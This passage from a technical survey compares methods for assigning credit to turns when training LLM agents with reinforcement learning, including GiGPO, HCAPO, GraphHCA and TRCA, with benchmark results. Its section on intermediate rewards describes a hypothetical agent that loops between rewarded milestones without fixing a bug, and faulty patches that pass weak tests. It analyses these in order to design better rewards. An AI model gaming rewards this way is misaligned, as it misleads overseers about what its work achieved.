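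| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement written without it | 0.17% | 47 |

Removing the error made almost no difference, because the model was very unlikely to succeed even from the correct steps before it. The wrong step therefore had an advantage close to zero, and a perfect process reward model that estimates value would hardly have penalized it. Substituting a better step did help, but most of the improvement came from the reference solution. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that revealed the final answer, but a replacement can still contain the key idea of a human-written proof.

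After this training and reinforcement learning, the model was nearly 14% more accurate than the original on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. That gain includes whatever reinforcement learning would have achieved by itself. The method also needs a written solution for every training problem, which mathematics datasets often include but many other tasks lack.

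## Assigning credit to turns when agents act over many steps, 2024 to 2026

A language model writes a maths solution as one uninterrupted text, but an agent that shops online or repairs software works in turns. It writes some reasoning and a tool call, waits for a web page or an error message, then writes again. Zhang puts agent tasks at between 10 and more than 100 turns, and cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a 64-turn attempt fails because of a wrong call at turn 3, GRPO penalizes the 61 later turns as heavily as the wrong call.

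By July 2026, Zhang had counted 31 credit assignment methods for agents or for a mixture of tasks, and 21 for reasoning alone. The methods below start from the final result and try to work out which turns deserve credit for it. They use critics, comparisons between attempts, hindsight, and updates concentrated on a few turns.

### What changes when a model uses tools

The text of a half-written maths solution is its whole state, but an agent's transcript leaves out much of what determines the environment's next reply, such as the contents of a file the agent hasn't opened. Two attempts with identical transcripts can therefore be in different situations. Replies can also vary, because a search engine may return different pages for the same query an hour later. Restarting an attempt from the middle, as VinePPO does for maths, is harder for agents because it requires restoring the website or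 computer to its earlier condition as well as feeding the old text back to the model.

An agent's actions also vary more than the lines of a proof. One turn may be a five-word search query and another a 200-line patch. Since GRPO gives every token the same credit, the patch affects the update far more than the query, even if the query mattered more to the outcome. Often only a few choices are decisive. An agent in a web shop can open the wrong product and go back, losing only two steps, but buying it ends the attempt.

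How much harder all this makes learning depends on the task, not just its length. Fifty turns with predictable replies may be easier to learn from than five with an erratic search engine. A task with many decisions also may not need a long context. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that a program can keep the context short by summarizing or discarding old turns.

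Evidence suggests that GRPO becomes unstable in this setting. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Training with GRPO often collapsed abruptly, particularly when the model wrote long reasoning. *RAGEN* (2025) described one such collapse, the "echo trap", in which the agent's responses narrow to a few repeated patterns. As attempts become alike, so do their rewards, which leaves GRPO with smaller differences to compare. This account comes from one study, and the collapses in *Turn-PPO* are not fully independent support for it, because Li and colleagues built their training code on RAGEN's.

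### A critic for whole turns

A critic can in principle give every token its own credit, but this is slow when an agent's attempts are long. If an attempt has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, one-step temporal-difference learning has to pass the result back through 10,000 predictions. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that one token-level method took more than 10 days to converge on a task where imitating successful attempts took less than a day.

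ArCHer treats each turn as a single action, which reduces the 10,000 predictions to 20. It trains two language models as critics, one for the action value Q(s,a) of a complete turn a and one for the value V(s). Training reduces two squared errors:

(Q(s,a) − r − γV̄(s'))²

(V(s) − Q̄(s,a'))²

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the two models, which keep the targets steady. In the second line, a' is a new turn that the current policy generates for the stored situation s, so the critics can learn from interactions that older versions of the policy collected. The advantage serves as the reward for the turn, and REINFORCE applies it to every token. If the courier robot wrote out each decision as a turn, every token of the turn in which it takes the key would get +0.4.

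Zhou and colleagues found that ArCHer needed about 100 times fewer samples than methods such as PPO, which discard old attempts. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. The figure counts interactions with the environment, not computing time, and ArCHer needs extra computation to train two more models and generate new turns for the second error. The paper did not include a comparison with GRPO, which had appeared only that month. The critics become unreliable when the policy writes turns unlike any in the stored data. Zhou and colleagues warn that a program learning from stored data alone often makes predictions that are far too high for unfamiliar actions.

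Turn-PPO is a simpler variant that keeps PPO but treats each turn as a step. The critic makes one prediction per turn, based on the whole history and the environment's latest reply. Generalized advantage estimation works as before, but with one residual per turn, and every token in the turn gets the resulting advantage. Because the weights on later residuals shrink with each turn instead of each token, they fade much more slowly. With λ = 0.95 and no discount, a residual one turn later keeps 95% of its weight, whereas at token level a residual 500 tokens later keeps less than a hundred-billionth.

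Li and colleagues also argue that a token-level critic has to learn two different kinds of change, because the state grows by one token within a turn but by an entire web page between turns. They report that PPO was more stable than GRPO on both of their tasks, and that turn-level PPO did better than ordinary token-level PPO. The two versions of PPO take the same amount of compute to run, but both need a critic, which GRPO does not.

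Other results are less favourable to critics. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compared token-level PPO with GRPO on ALFWorld. PPO scored 80.4% to GRPO's 77.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 54.4% to GRPO's 72.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Peng and colleagues, who developed HiPER, later got 68.2% from PPO at the smaller size. Such a large gap between two implementations of PPO makes it hard to judge how good critics are in general.

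### Comparing actions taken from the same state

The method that Feng and colleagues proposed, GiGPO, needs no critic. When an agent makes eight attempts at one task, several of them usually pass through the same room or web page. GiGPO finds these repeated states once the attempts are over and compares what followed from each action taken there. Its credit has two parts:

A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

Aˢ = (Rₜ − mean Rₜ over all visits to the same state) / F

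Aᴱ is GRPO's credit for the whole attempt, and Rₜ is the discounted return from turn t onward. In both parts, the divisor F is either the standard deviation of that part's returns or 1. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1. The table applies the formulas to the five earlier courier runs, with F = 1 and no discount.

| Run | Key | Aisle | Door | Whole-run credit | Step credit for the key choice | Step credit for the aisle |
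|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taken | Left | Opens | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.33 |
| 2 | Taken | Right | Opens | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.33 |
| 3 | Taken | Left | Lock jams | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.67 |
| 4 | Skipped | Left | Stays shut | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | Skipped | Right | Stays shut | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

All five runs share the starting state, so the step credit for the key choice is the same as GRPO's. At the aisles, the runs form two groups, runs 1 to 3 and runs 4 and 5. Runs 4 and 5 had no chance of opening the door, and their choice of aisle no longer gets negative step credit. For runs 1 to 3, the baseline is now their own average return of 0.67 instead of the overall average of 0.4. The jammed lock in run 3 still counts against the left aisle, because each aisle choice gets credit from the result of its own run.

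Over many runs, with the averages fixed at their true values, the step credit for the aisle has a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.24 under GRPO. Adding the whole-run credit raises the variance to 0.48, but it also doubles the average credit for taking the key. When the sum is scaled down to the same size as GRPO's credit, its variance is 0.12, so some of the noise returns.

The discount matters when an agent corrects its own mistake. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent opens the wrong product, returns to the search results, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent goes to the next page of results and fails. Suppose the purchase earns a reward of 1 and comes one step after the agent opens the right product. At γ = 0.95, opening the right product has a return of 0.95, opening the wrong one 0.86 and going to the next page 0. This ranking is sensible, but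 opening the wrong product still gets a credit of +0.26, because its return is above the average of 0.60.

The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
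| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

Both methods used the same settings and the same number of attempts, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, similar gains are possible without step-level credit. DAPO, which refines GRPO by changing how it samples and clips, reached 66.1% on WebShop with the smaller model, about the same as GiGPO. GiGPO with the same refinements reached 75.0%, so the two kinds of improvement seem to work better together than either does alone.

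GiGPO's extra calculations took 0.54 seconds in a training step of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (Feng and colleagues give the share as less than 0.002%, which looks like the fraction 0.0015 with a percent sign added.)

If no state repeats, the step credit is always 0 and GiGPO becomes GRPO. On ALFWorld more than 65% of states recurred, partly because an untrained agent keeps returning to the same states. By the end of training, most groups contained six to eight visits, because all eight attempts had begun to follow much the same route. Such agreement is a sign of success, but it leaves less to learn from, because attempts that all take the same action from a state give no information about the alternatives.

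Different states can also look the same. Suppose the courier's camera doesn't show whether the robot is carrying the key. All five runs then look identical at the aisles, and GiGPO again penalizes runs 4 and 5 for their choice of aisle. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) addresses such misleading comparisons by grouping states by how they change as well as how they look.

Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, keep every step with a matching observation and give more weight to those with a similar history. The baseline for a step is a weighted average of returns from other attempts:

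baseline = Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(−dⱼ/τ)

Here dⱼ is the distance between the two histories and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The program measures distance using a frozen language model's internal representation of the recent turns, plus simple counts such as the number of steps so far. In run 4, where the robot skipped the key, the other four runs have returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and weighting them equally gives a baseline of 0.5. If run 5, which also skipped the key, gets three times the weight of each of the others, the baseline falls to 0.33, closer to the true value of 0. The method then adds credit for short-term progress, which is the change in estimated value over the next two turns.

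This method reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, up to 15.4 and 6.5 points above GRPO. Replacing the similarity weights with equal ones lowered the smaller model's scores by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop. Including a step's own attempt in its baseline lowered scores more, by 6.3 and 19.0 points, which suggests much of the benefit comes from keeping the baseline independent of the attempt.

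The reported gains also imply that GRPO reached 72.9% on WebShop in this comparison, well above the 66.1% that Feng and colleagues measured. Papers that copy the older figure may therefore overstate their improvement over GRPO.

### Judging turns in hindsight

The original hindsight method had to train a separate model to estimate how much more likely an action becomes once the result is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action that it took. For an action a of |a| tokens, the score is

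p(a) = exp[ (1/(5|a|)) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | earlier text, final state) ]

This is the typical probability of a token in the action, and the factor of 5 compresses the differences between actions. HCAPO divides each score by the average score in the same attempt, limits the ratio ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the discounted return by it:

Qₜ = ρₜ · γᵀ⁻ᵗR

It then subtracts the group's mean from each value, divides by the group's standard deviation and adds the result to GRPO's credit. In successful attempts it ignores negative results, so hindsight never lowers the credit of a turn that led to success.

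HCAPO departs greatly from the original theory by dividing by the attempt's average instead of the probability of the same action without hindsight. Given that the courier's door opened, the probabilities are 1 for taking the key, 0.5 for the chosen aisle and 1 for trying the lock, and the theory's ratios are 2, 1 and 1. HCAPO's scores for the same actions are 1, 0.87 and 1, which give ratios of 1.05, 0.91 and 1.05. The aisle correctly gets less credit than the key, but trying the lock gets as much as the key, even though the robot always tries the lock. The method rewards actions that look natural given the result, including habitual ones that made no difference.

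It also cannot find good turns in failed attempts. The return of a failed attempt is 0, so Qₜ is 0 for every turn, whatever the ratio.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Its lead over GiGPO is doubtful. Tan and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers and included only the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation, which scored 90.8% and 72.8%. The version without that division (F = 1) scored 75.2% on WebShop, more than HCAPO, and all these differences between HCAPO and GiGPO are within the variation between training runs. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, the simple average of HCAPO's scores with the 7-billion-parameter model is 47.3%, although the paper prints 48.3%. GiGPO's average is 47.2%.

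The evidence that the hindsight term helps GRPO is better. When Tan and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%. On WebShop, agents trained with the term finished in about 5.8 steps, compared with about 7.8 for GRPO's agents.

When the model judged turns in hindsight, it rated cleaning an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the necessary steps before it, such as walking to the sink. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced each turn's value with the average of that value and the next turn's. Success on ALFWorld rose from 91.4% to 96.9% with the larger model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% with the smaller one.

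Scoring the actions took 8.3% of training time, because the model only reads existing text and doesn't generate any. The method depends on how well the model can judge its own actions, so Tan and colleagues expect it to be limited in small models. The scoring prompt is also unlike anything the agent sees when it acts, because it reveals the ending.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that in some tasks this extra pass is unnecessary. Let Φ(s) be the probability that the policy eventually succeeds from state s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a given success is

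h(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(success | s,a) / Φ(s)

If the action always leads to the same next state s', then P(success | s,a) is simply Φ(s'). Dividing both sides by π(a|s) gives

h(a|s) / π(a|s) = Φ(s') / Φ(s)

The hindsight ratio therefore requires only one number per state and no model of action probabilities. For the courier's key, the formula gives 0.8/0.4 = 2, as before. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of the ratio, log Φ(s') − log Φ(s), as the credit for a step. Since Φ is the policy's value when success earns a reward of 1, hindsight credit in such tasks is a change in value, which a critic also measures.

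To estimate Φ, the program merges identical states from all attempts into one graph and solves

Φ(s) = γ · average of Φ(s') over the observed next states

with Φ fixed at 1 for success and 0 for failure. A γ below 1 makes detours cost something and guarantees a single solution even if the graph contains loops. The program then standardizes the credit among actions from the same state and adds it to GRPO's.

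The five courier runs show the benefit of merging. With γ close to 1, Φ is 0.67 when the robot is at the lock with the key. Both aisles lead there, so both get a step credit of exactly 0 in every run, whereas GiGPO penalized the left aisle for the jammed lock. Taking the key gets +0.82 in all three runs where the robot took it, including run 3, and skipping it gets −1.22. GRPO's standardized credit for run 3 is −0.82, so at equal weights the two cancel and the robot isn't penalized for correctly taking the key.

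Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA achieved success rates on ALFWorld up to 24.6 points above GRPO and up to 4.7 points above the best step-level method they compared. It also led on WebShop and on a visual version of Sokoban. GraphHCA needs no extra pass through the model, while HCAPO took about 10 seconds to assign credit in the same comparison.

The derivation fails when the same action can lead to different states, as with the courier's lock. The robot tries the lock the same way each time, but GraphHCA gives the attempt positive credit if the lock opens and negative credit if it jams. The derivation also assumes the chance of success depends only on the current state, which is false if states that look alike have different histories. Like GiGPO, GraphHCA has nothing to merge when states never repeat.

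### Concentrating updates on some turns

If only a few choices decide the outcome, training could skip the others. *CARL* (2025) describes a method that starts new branches where the policy's entropy is high, meaning that its probability is spread over several possible actions, and trains only on actions taken in states it classifies as critical. In its ablations, training on only those actions worked better than training on all of them, and giving each action its own credit worked better than crediting each with the final outcome.

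Skipping updates also saves computation, but uncertainty doesn't always show which choices matter. The courier is equally uncertain about the aisle and the key, with even odds for each, but only the key matters. Confident mistakes are a worse problem, because a method guided by uncertainty would be unlikely to explore alternatives to them.

Self-Credit, which Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, published in October 2026, has the agent name the important turns itself. Agents on long search tasks often have to summarize their history when it no longer fits in the context. Self-Credit requires each summary to cite the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. The program then multiplies GRPO's credit for each turn by a weight:

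Âₜ = wₜÂ

An agent could earn extra credit by citing everything, so the weight also depends on which other attempts cite a similar turn.

| Turn | Weight in a successful attempt | Weight in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Not cited | 1 | 1 |
| Cited by at least two successful attempts and no failed ones | w_s, the largest bonus | – |
| Cited by at least two failed attempts and no successful ones | – | w_f, a penalty of 1 or more |
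| Cited by both successful and failed attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, with no such pattern | β, a smaller bonus | 1 |

Two searches count as similar if they retrieve largely the same documents. The penalty w_f starts high and falls during training to allow more exploration later.

Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches in a fixed collection of documents. It raised accuracy by 37.0 points over the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and by 36.2 points over the 32-billion one. It beat the strongest of the trained baselines, which included GRPO and GiGPO, by 8.5 and 5.6 points. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads over the baselines amount to about seven and five questions. On two other search benchmarks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the leads were 4.9 and 4.7 points.

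The method adds little computation because the agent has to write summaries anyway and the comparison uses attempts that GRPO has already collected. It requires turns that the program can match across attempts. It also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result, but they often depend on each other. For example, a search may be valuable only because of what the agent looked up next.

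Because the weights are always positive, Self-Credit can make a turn's credit larger but cannot change its sign. If the courier cited the key in all three runs that took it, the key would have mixed results and a weight of 1. In run 3, Self-Credit would still penalize the robot for taking the key, exactly as GRPO does.

### From household tasks to software

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks in small, simulated worlds. In these experiments, agents had at most 50 steps per attempt in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and HCAPO's search agents had four turns. The ALFWorld prompt also lists the currently possible actions. ALFWorld is nearly solved, since Han and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeds on 96.4% of its tasks without any training on them, though on only 49.2% of WebShop's. Gains on ALFWorld with models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters therefore show that a method can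 help a weak agent learn a simple task, but they are little evidence of how it would affect strong agents on hard tasks.

GiGPO and GraphHCA depend on agents reaching the same state more than once, which rarely happens in software tasks. A room in ALFWorld looks the same on every visit, but each edit changes the program. Even if two attempts had a 50% chance of making the same edit each time, they would have the same program after ten edits only about once in 1,000 cases. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, but if two programs differ by a single character, one may pass its tests while the other doesn't run.

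The other approaches don't need exact repetition, but each has a different problem. A turn-level critic would have to predict success from a transcript of more than 100,000 tokens while learning only from a reward at the end. HCAPO can score any transcript, but it would have to identify which of 60 turns made the tests pass, and it has already given too little credit to a walk to the sink. Self-Credit could match turns that open the same file, but opening a file is rarely the decisive step in fixing it.

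The final result is also less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite findings that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench comes from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. All the methods here treat the final result as correct, so when a faulty patch passes the tests, they reward the turns that produced it.

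## Designing intermediate rewards for agents: checks, judges, rubrics and milestones, 2025 to 2026

Turn-level methods for agents mostly divide credit for the final result among the turns. A designer can also add new information by rewarding events during the attempt, such as a search that returns a useful page. A program, a record of earlier successes, a known answer, a trained model, or a language model following written criteria must then confirm that the event happened and deserved a reward. These sources differ in reliability, but even a perfectly accurate check can teach an agent the wrong behaviour if the designer ties the reward to it poorly.

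### A reward for fixing bugs

Suppose an agent has 20 turns to fix a bug. The designer gives a reward of 0.2 each time the agent runs a script that reproduces the bug, 0.2 each time it opens the faulty file, and 1 if the finished program passes hidden tests. An agent that reproduces the bug, opens the file and fixes it receives 1.4. Another agent alternates between running the script and opening the file, ten times each, and receives 20 × 0.2 = 4 without changing any code. If GRPO compared these two attempts, it would penalize the one that fixed the bug.

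The rewards can also distort a choice between two reasonable strategies, which is harder to spot than the loop. Suppose a thorough strategy always reproduces the bug and opens the file, and it fixes 30% of bugs. A direct strategy opens the file without reproducing the bug and fixes 45%. The table shows what each strategy earns under three possible repairs to the rewards.

| Reward design | Run that fixes the bug | Run that loops | Thorough strategy, average | Direct strategy, average |
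|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every time | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Pay each milestone once | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Pay once, and only if the tests pass | 1.4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Pay the change in a potential | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Rewarding each milestone only once stops the loop, but still favours the thorough strategy, which fixes fewer bugs. The program also has to remember which milestones it has rewarded, as a reward machine does. And the agent gets no reward for rerunning the script after an edit, even though that is a sensible way to check a fix.

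Giving milestone rewards only when the final tests pass ranks the strategies correctly here. If the direct strategy fixed only 34% of bugs, the ranking would be wrong, because its average reward would be 0.41 against 0.42 for the other strategy. The larger drawback is that failed attempts earn nothing, so the milestones don't help an agent that never fixes a bug. The designer must still reward each milestone only once, or an agent could collect extra reward by repeating milestones before it fixes the bug.

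In the potential-based version, the potential rises by 0.2 at each milestone and returns to 0 when the attempt ends. This preserves the order of the strategies whatever their success rates. But, as with other potential-based rewards, GRPO learns nothing from the milestones if it compares only total rewards.

None of these repairs corrects a mistaken check. For example, if the designer uses a human programmer's fix to decide which file is faulty, an agent that finds an equally good fix in another file doesn't get the reward.

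### Rewards that a program can check

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether intermediate rewards work better when each one is credited to the turn that produced it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions in two turns, first searching Wikipedia once and then answering. The search turn received 0.2 if the tool ran without an error and 0.5 if an accepted answer appeared in the results. The final turn received 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the response contained an accepted answer, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

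One version of GRPO standardizes the search rewards and the final rewards separately across the group, which gives two advantages, Aᴵ and Aᴼ. The answer turn gets Aᴼ and the search turn gets Aᴵ + αAᴼ, where α discounts the later result. For example, if α = 1, Aᴵ = +1 and Aᴼ = −1, the search turn gets a credit of 0 and the answer turn gets −1.

| Training | Tool reward (maximum 0.2) | Exact match |
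|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.06 | 4.7% |
| Final rewards only | 0 | 0% |
| All rewards merged into one total | 0.20 | 33.5% |
| Each reward at its own turn | 0.20 | 50.1% |

The agent trained on final rewards alone stopped using the search tool correctly and ended up worse than the base model. Because its training collapsed, the 50-point gap is weak evidence of how well outcome rewards work when training is stable. The comparison with merged rewards is more informative because both agents could earn the same rewards. Still, the lead of nearly 17 points may not come entirely from how credit was assigned, since standardizing the two kinds of reward separately also changes their relative weight.

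This form of GRPO becomes impractical for longer tasks because it compares several actions from the same state at every turn. With G choices per turn, a task of K turns requires Gᴷ⁻¹ attempts. With the 21 attempts per question that Wei and colleagues used, a four-turn task would need 21³ = 9,261 attempts.

PPO avoids this growth because its critic can use a reward wherever it arrives. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its success rate was 38.3% with outcome rewards, 50.8% with merged rewards and 65.6% with rewards at each turn. The agent earned 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 0.5 for correct formatting, and lost 0.1 for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. Each puzzle had only one box, so the agent earned the box reward when it solved the puzzle. The useful early feedback must therefore have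 come mostly from the formatting reward and the step penalty.

### Milestones from successful attempts

A program can easily check whether a search tool returned an error, but not whether an agent operating a phone has made progress on a task such as sending a photo. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, take the intermediate goals from attempts that succeeded. (A GUI agent operates apps through the screen, as a person does.) Their method, ADMIRE, works as follows:

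1. When an attempt at a task succeeds, a language model condenses it into an ordered list of K milestones, such as "Search button clicked".
2. If a later attempt finds a better route, the language model revises the list.
3. At each step, the program compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone on the list. It converts both texts into vectors and measures the cosine similarity between them. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent has reached the milestone and the program moves on to the next one.
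4. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone get a milestone reward, equal to the similarity.
5. In a failed attempt that reached k milestones, every step gets k/K, and the steps that reached a milestone get a bonus.

The program adds these rewards to the outcome reward and a penalty for badly formed actions, and reduces their weight as training goes on. If a failed attempt reached two of four milestones, each of its steps gets 0.5, including the mistake that caused the failure. This part of the reward is episode-level credit that can take more than two values. Removing it hurt performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried, which suggests that much of ADMIRE's benefit comes from ranking failed attempts rather than from identifying the important steps.

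| Training reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 18.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process | 27.5% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 28.4% | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

AndroidWorld consists of tasks in Android apps, and MobileMiniWob++ tests whether the skills carry over to tasks outside the training set. Zheng and colleagues highlight an improvement of more than 10 points over the untrained models on AndroidWorld. ADMIRE's lead over outcome rewards is smaller, at 4.3 points for both model sizes, and its lead over fixed human milestones is 2.6 points. On the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, the larger model's success rate fell from 14.3% to 9.5% with outcome rewards and rose to 19.0% with ADMIRE. These rates correspond to 3, 2 and 4 tasks out of 21,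 so the differences may be only one or two tasks.

ADMIRE rewards milestones in order and only once, which prevents the bug-fixing agent's loop. However, the program checks the description of an action rather than its effect, so it could still count a click that the app ignored. The method also has no milestones for a task until an attempt at it has succeeded.

### Using the known answer

Training tasks often come with a correct solution, which the designer can use to judge intermediate turns as long as the agent cannot see it. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) applies this to an agent that writes a Python function for a colleague, played by another language model that can see the reference code. The agent starts with a vague description and has up to ten rounds to ask questions before it submits its code. It earns a reward of 0 or 1, depending on ten hidden unit tests.

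The critic in SWEET-RL also takes the reference code as input. Suppose the function has to ignore negative numbers, but the description doesn't mention this. The critic needs the reference to identify a question about negative numbers as particularly useful. Once trained, the agent runs without the critic or the reference.

The critic is a language model whose score for a turn is based on the average log probability of the turn's tokens. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a better result than the other. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the turn scores in the better and the worse attempt, training raises

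P(better attempt wins) = 1/(1 + exp(S⁻ − S⁺))

With sums of 1.5 and 0.5, this is 0.73. As with PRIME's token rewards, many divisions of credit fit the labels equally well, but here the reference code gives the critic grounds for favoring some of them. Zhou et al. report success and win rates 6 points higher than those of other multi-turn methods on their two tasks, programming and web page design. Their simulated colleagues could always consult an exact reference, which real colleagues usually don't have.

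For a search agent, a program can measure directly how much a turn helped. It asks how probable the correct answer is under the agent's own model before and after the turn, and pays the difference:

rₜ = P(answer | text up to turn t) − P(answer | text up to turn t − 1)

IGPO uses this kind of *information gain* to reward queries to a web search engine. *CIGPO* (2026) adapts it to agents that select passages from a fixed set of documents, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which unfinished searches to extend.

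Suppose an agent is asked where the director of a film was born. The probability of the correct answer starts at 0.05, rises to 0.10 when a first search finds the director's name, and reaches 0.80 when a second finds the birthplace. Each search earns the increase in probability, so the first earns 0.05 and the second 0.70, although the agent could not have made the second search without the first. An algorithm that also credits each turn with later gains would give the first search 0.75. Repeating a search earns nothing unless it changes the probability, so the agent cannot accumulate reward through a simple loop.

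The evidence for this reward is mixed. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists IGPO's average across seven question-answering datasets as 37.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 46.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one. GiGPO, which uses only final results, averaged 42.1% and 47.2%. The reward may suit larger models better because it relies on the agent's own probabilities, but two model sizes are too few to establish this.

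### Learned scores for promise and progress

A trained model can estimate a turn's usefulness without access to the answer. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that the correctness labels used for maths steps do not suit agents, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back. Their model instead predicts a turn's *promise*, which is its action value, and its *progress*, which is its advantage. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the name AgentPRM earlier for a different method.

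The model outputs only one number, the promise. Progress is the change in that number from one turn to the next, and it enters through an extra term in the training loss:

loss = error in promise + β × error in progress

Suppose the true promise of two consecutive turns is 0.50 and 0.60, so the true progress is 0.10. Model A predicts 0.45 and 0.65, and model B predicts 0.55 and 0.65. Both are off by 0.05 on each turn, but A estimates the progress as 0.20 while B correctly estimates it as 0.10, so the extra term favours B. Xi and colleagues get their training targets from temporal-difference residuals with generalized advantage estimation, which takes less compute than restarting the agent many times from each turn.

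The scores guided beam search. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter agent that keeps eight partial attempts and tries eight actions from each.

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's lead is large in the web shop and in TextCraft, a crafting game, but not in BabyAI, a small grid world. These figures come from using the scores to choose actions at run time, which requires an environment where the agent can try several actions from the same point. They do not measure how well a policy would learn from the scores.

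Xi and colleagues justify the progress term with the example of an agent that must log in before posting a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box, so a scorer might penalize a necessary step. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it does not quite fit their own definitions. If promise is the chance of eventual success, opening the login page should not lower it. The risk comes from a scorer that has learned to reward resemblance to the target page as if it were success.

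### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for grading. TRCA applies a rubric to what changes in the environment after each action. Before training, a language model writes criteria for each type of task. *Evidence* criteria cover useful information the agent finds, *execution* criteria cover completed parts of the task, and *invalidity* criteria cover actions the environment cannot carry out. During training, a program checks which criteria each turn meets, without calling a judge model.

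Zhang and colleagues designed TRCA for agents that rarely succeed. In their sample, 96.5% of attempts by an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed, and 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare contained no success. But human annotators and a language model found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions from failed attempts.

TRCA combines two rewards:

r = (1 − λ)r_F + λr_B

The foundational reward r_F pays for an evidence or execution criterion every time a turn meets it, and subtracts for invalid actions. The breakthrough reward r_B pays only the first time. With the usual λ of 0.8, a repeated milestone still earns a fifth of its original reward. In the bug-fixing example, the looping agent would earn 0.2 for each milestone and 0.04 for each repeat, a total of 0.4 + 18 × 0.04 = 1.12 in 20 turns. This is less than the 1.4 for fixing the bug, but in 50 turns the loop would earn 2.32.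 (TRCA also compares whole attempts by their final results and turns taken from similar states, which would counteract the loop to some extent.)

Setting λ to 1 stops rewarding repeats, but it also removes the penalty for invalid actions, because the breakthrough reward ignores them. Success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3% with this setting, but since both things changed at once, the drop does not show that rewarding repeats is useful. Zhang and colleagues define the breakthrough reward as the change in a potential, but the potential does not return to 0 at the end, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply.

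With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded on 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 72.8% for GiGPO. It also learned faster than GRPO. On one kind of ALFWorld task, it reached 69.2% after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. The rubric gives TRCA task information that GiGPO and GRPO do not get, so the gains reflect that information as well as how TRCA assigns credit.

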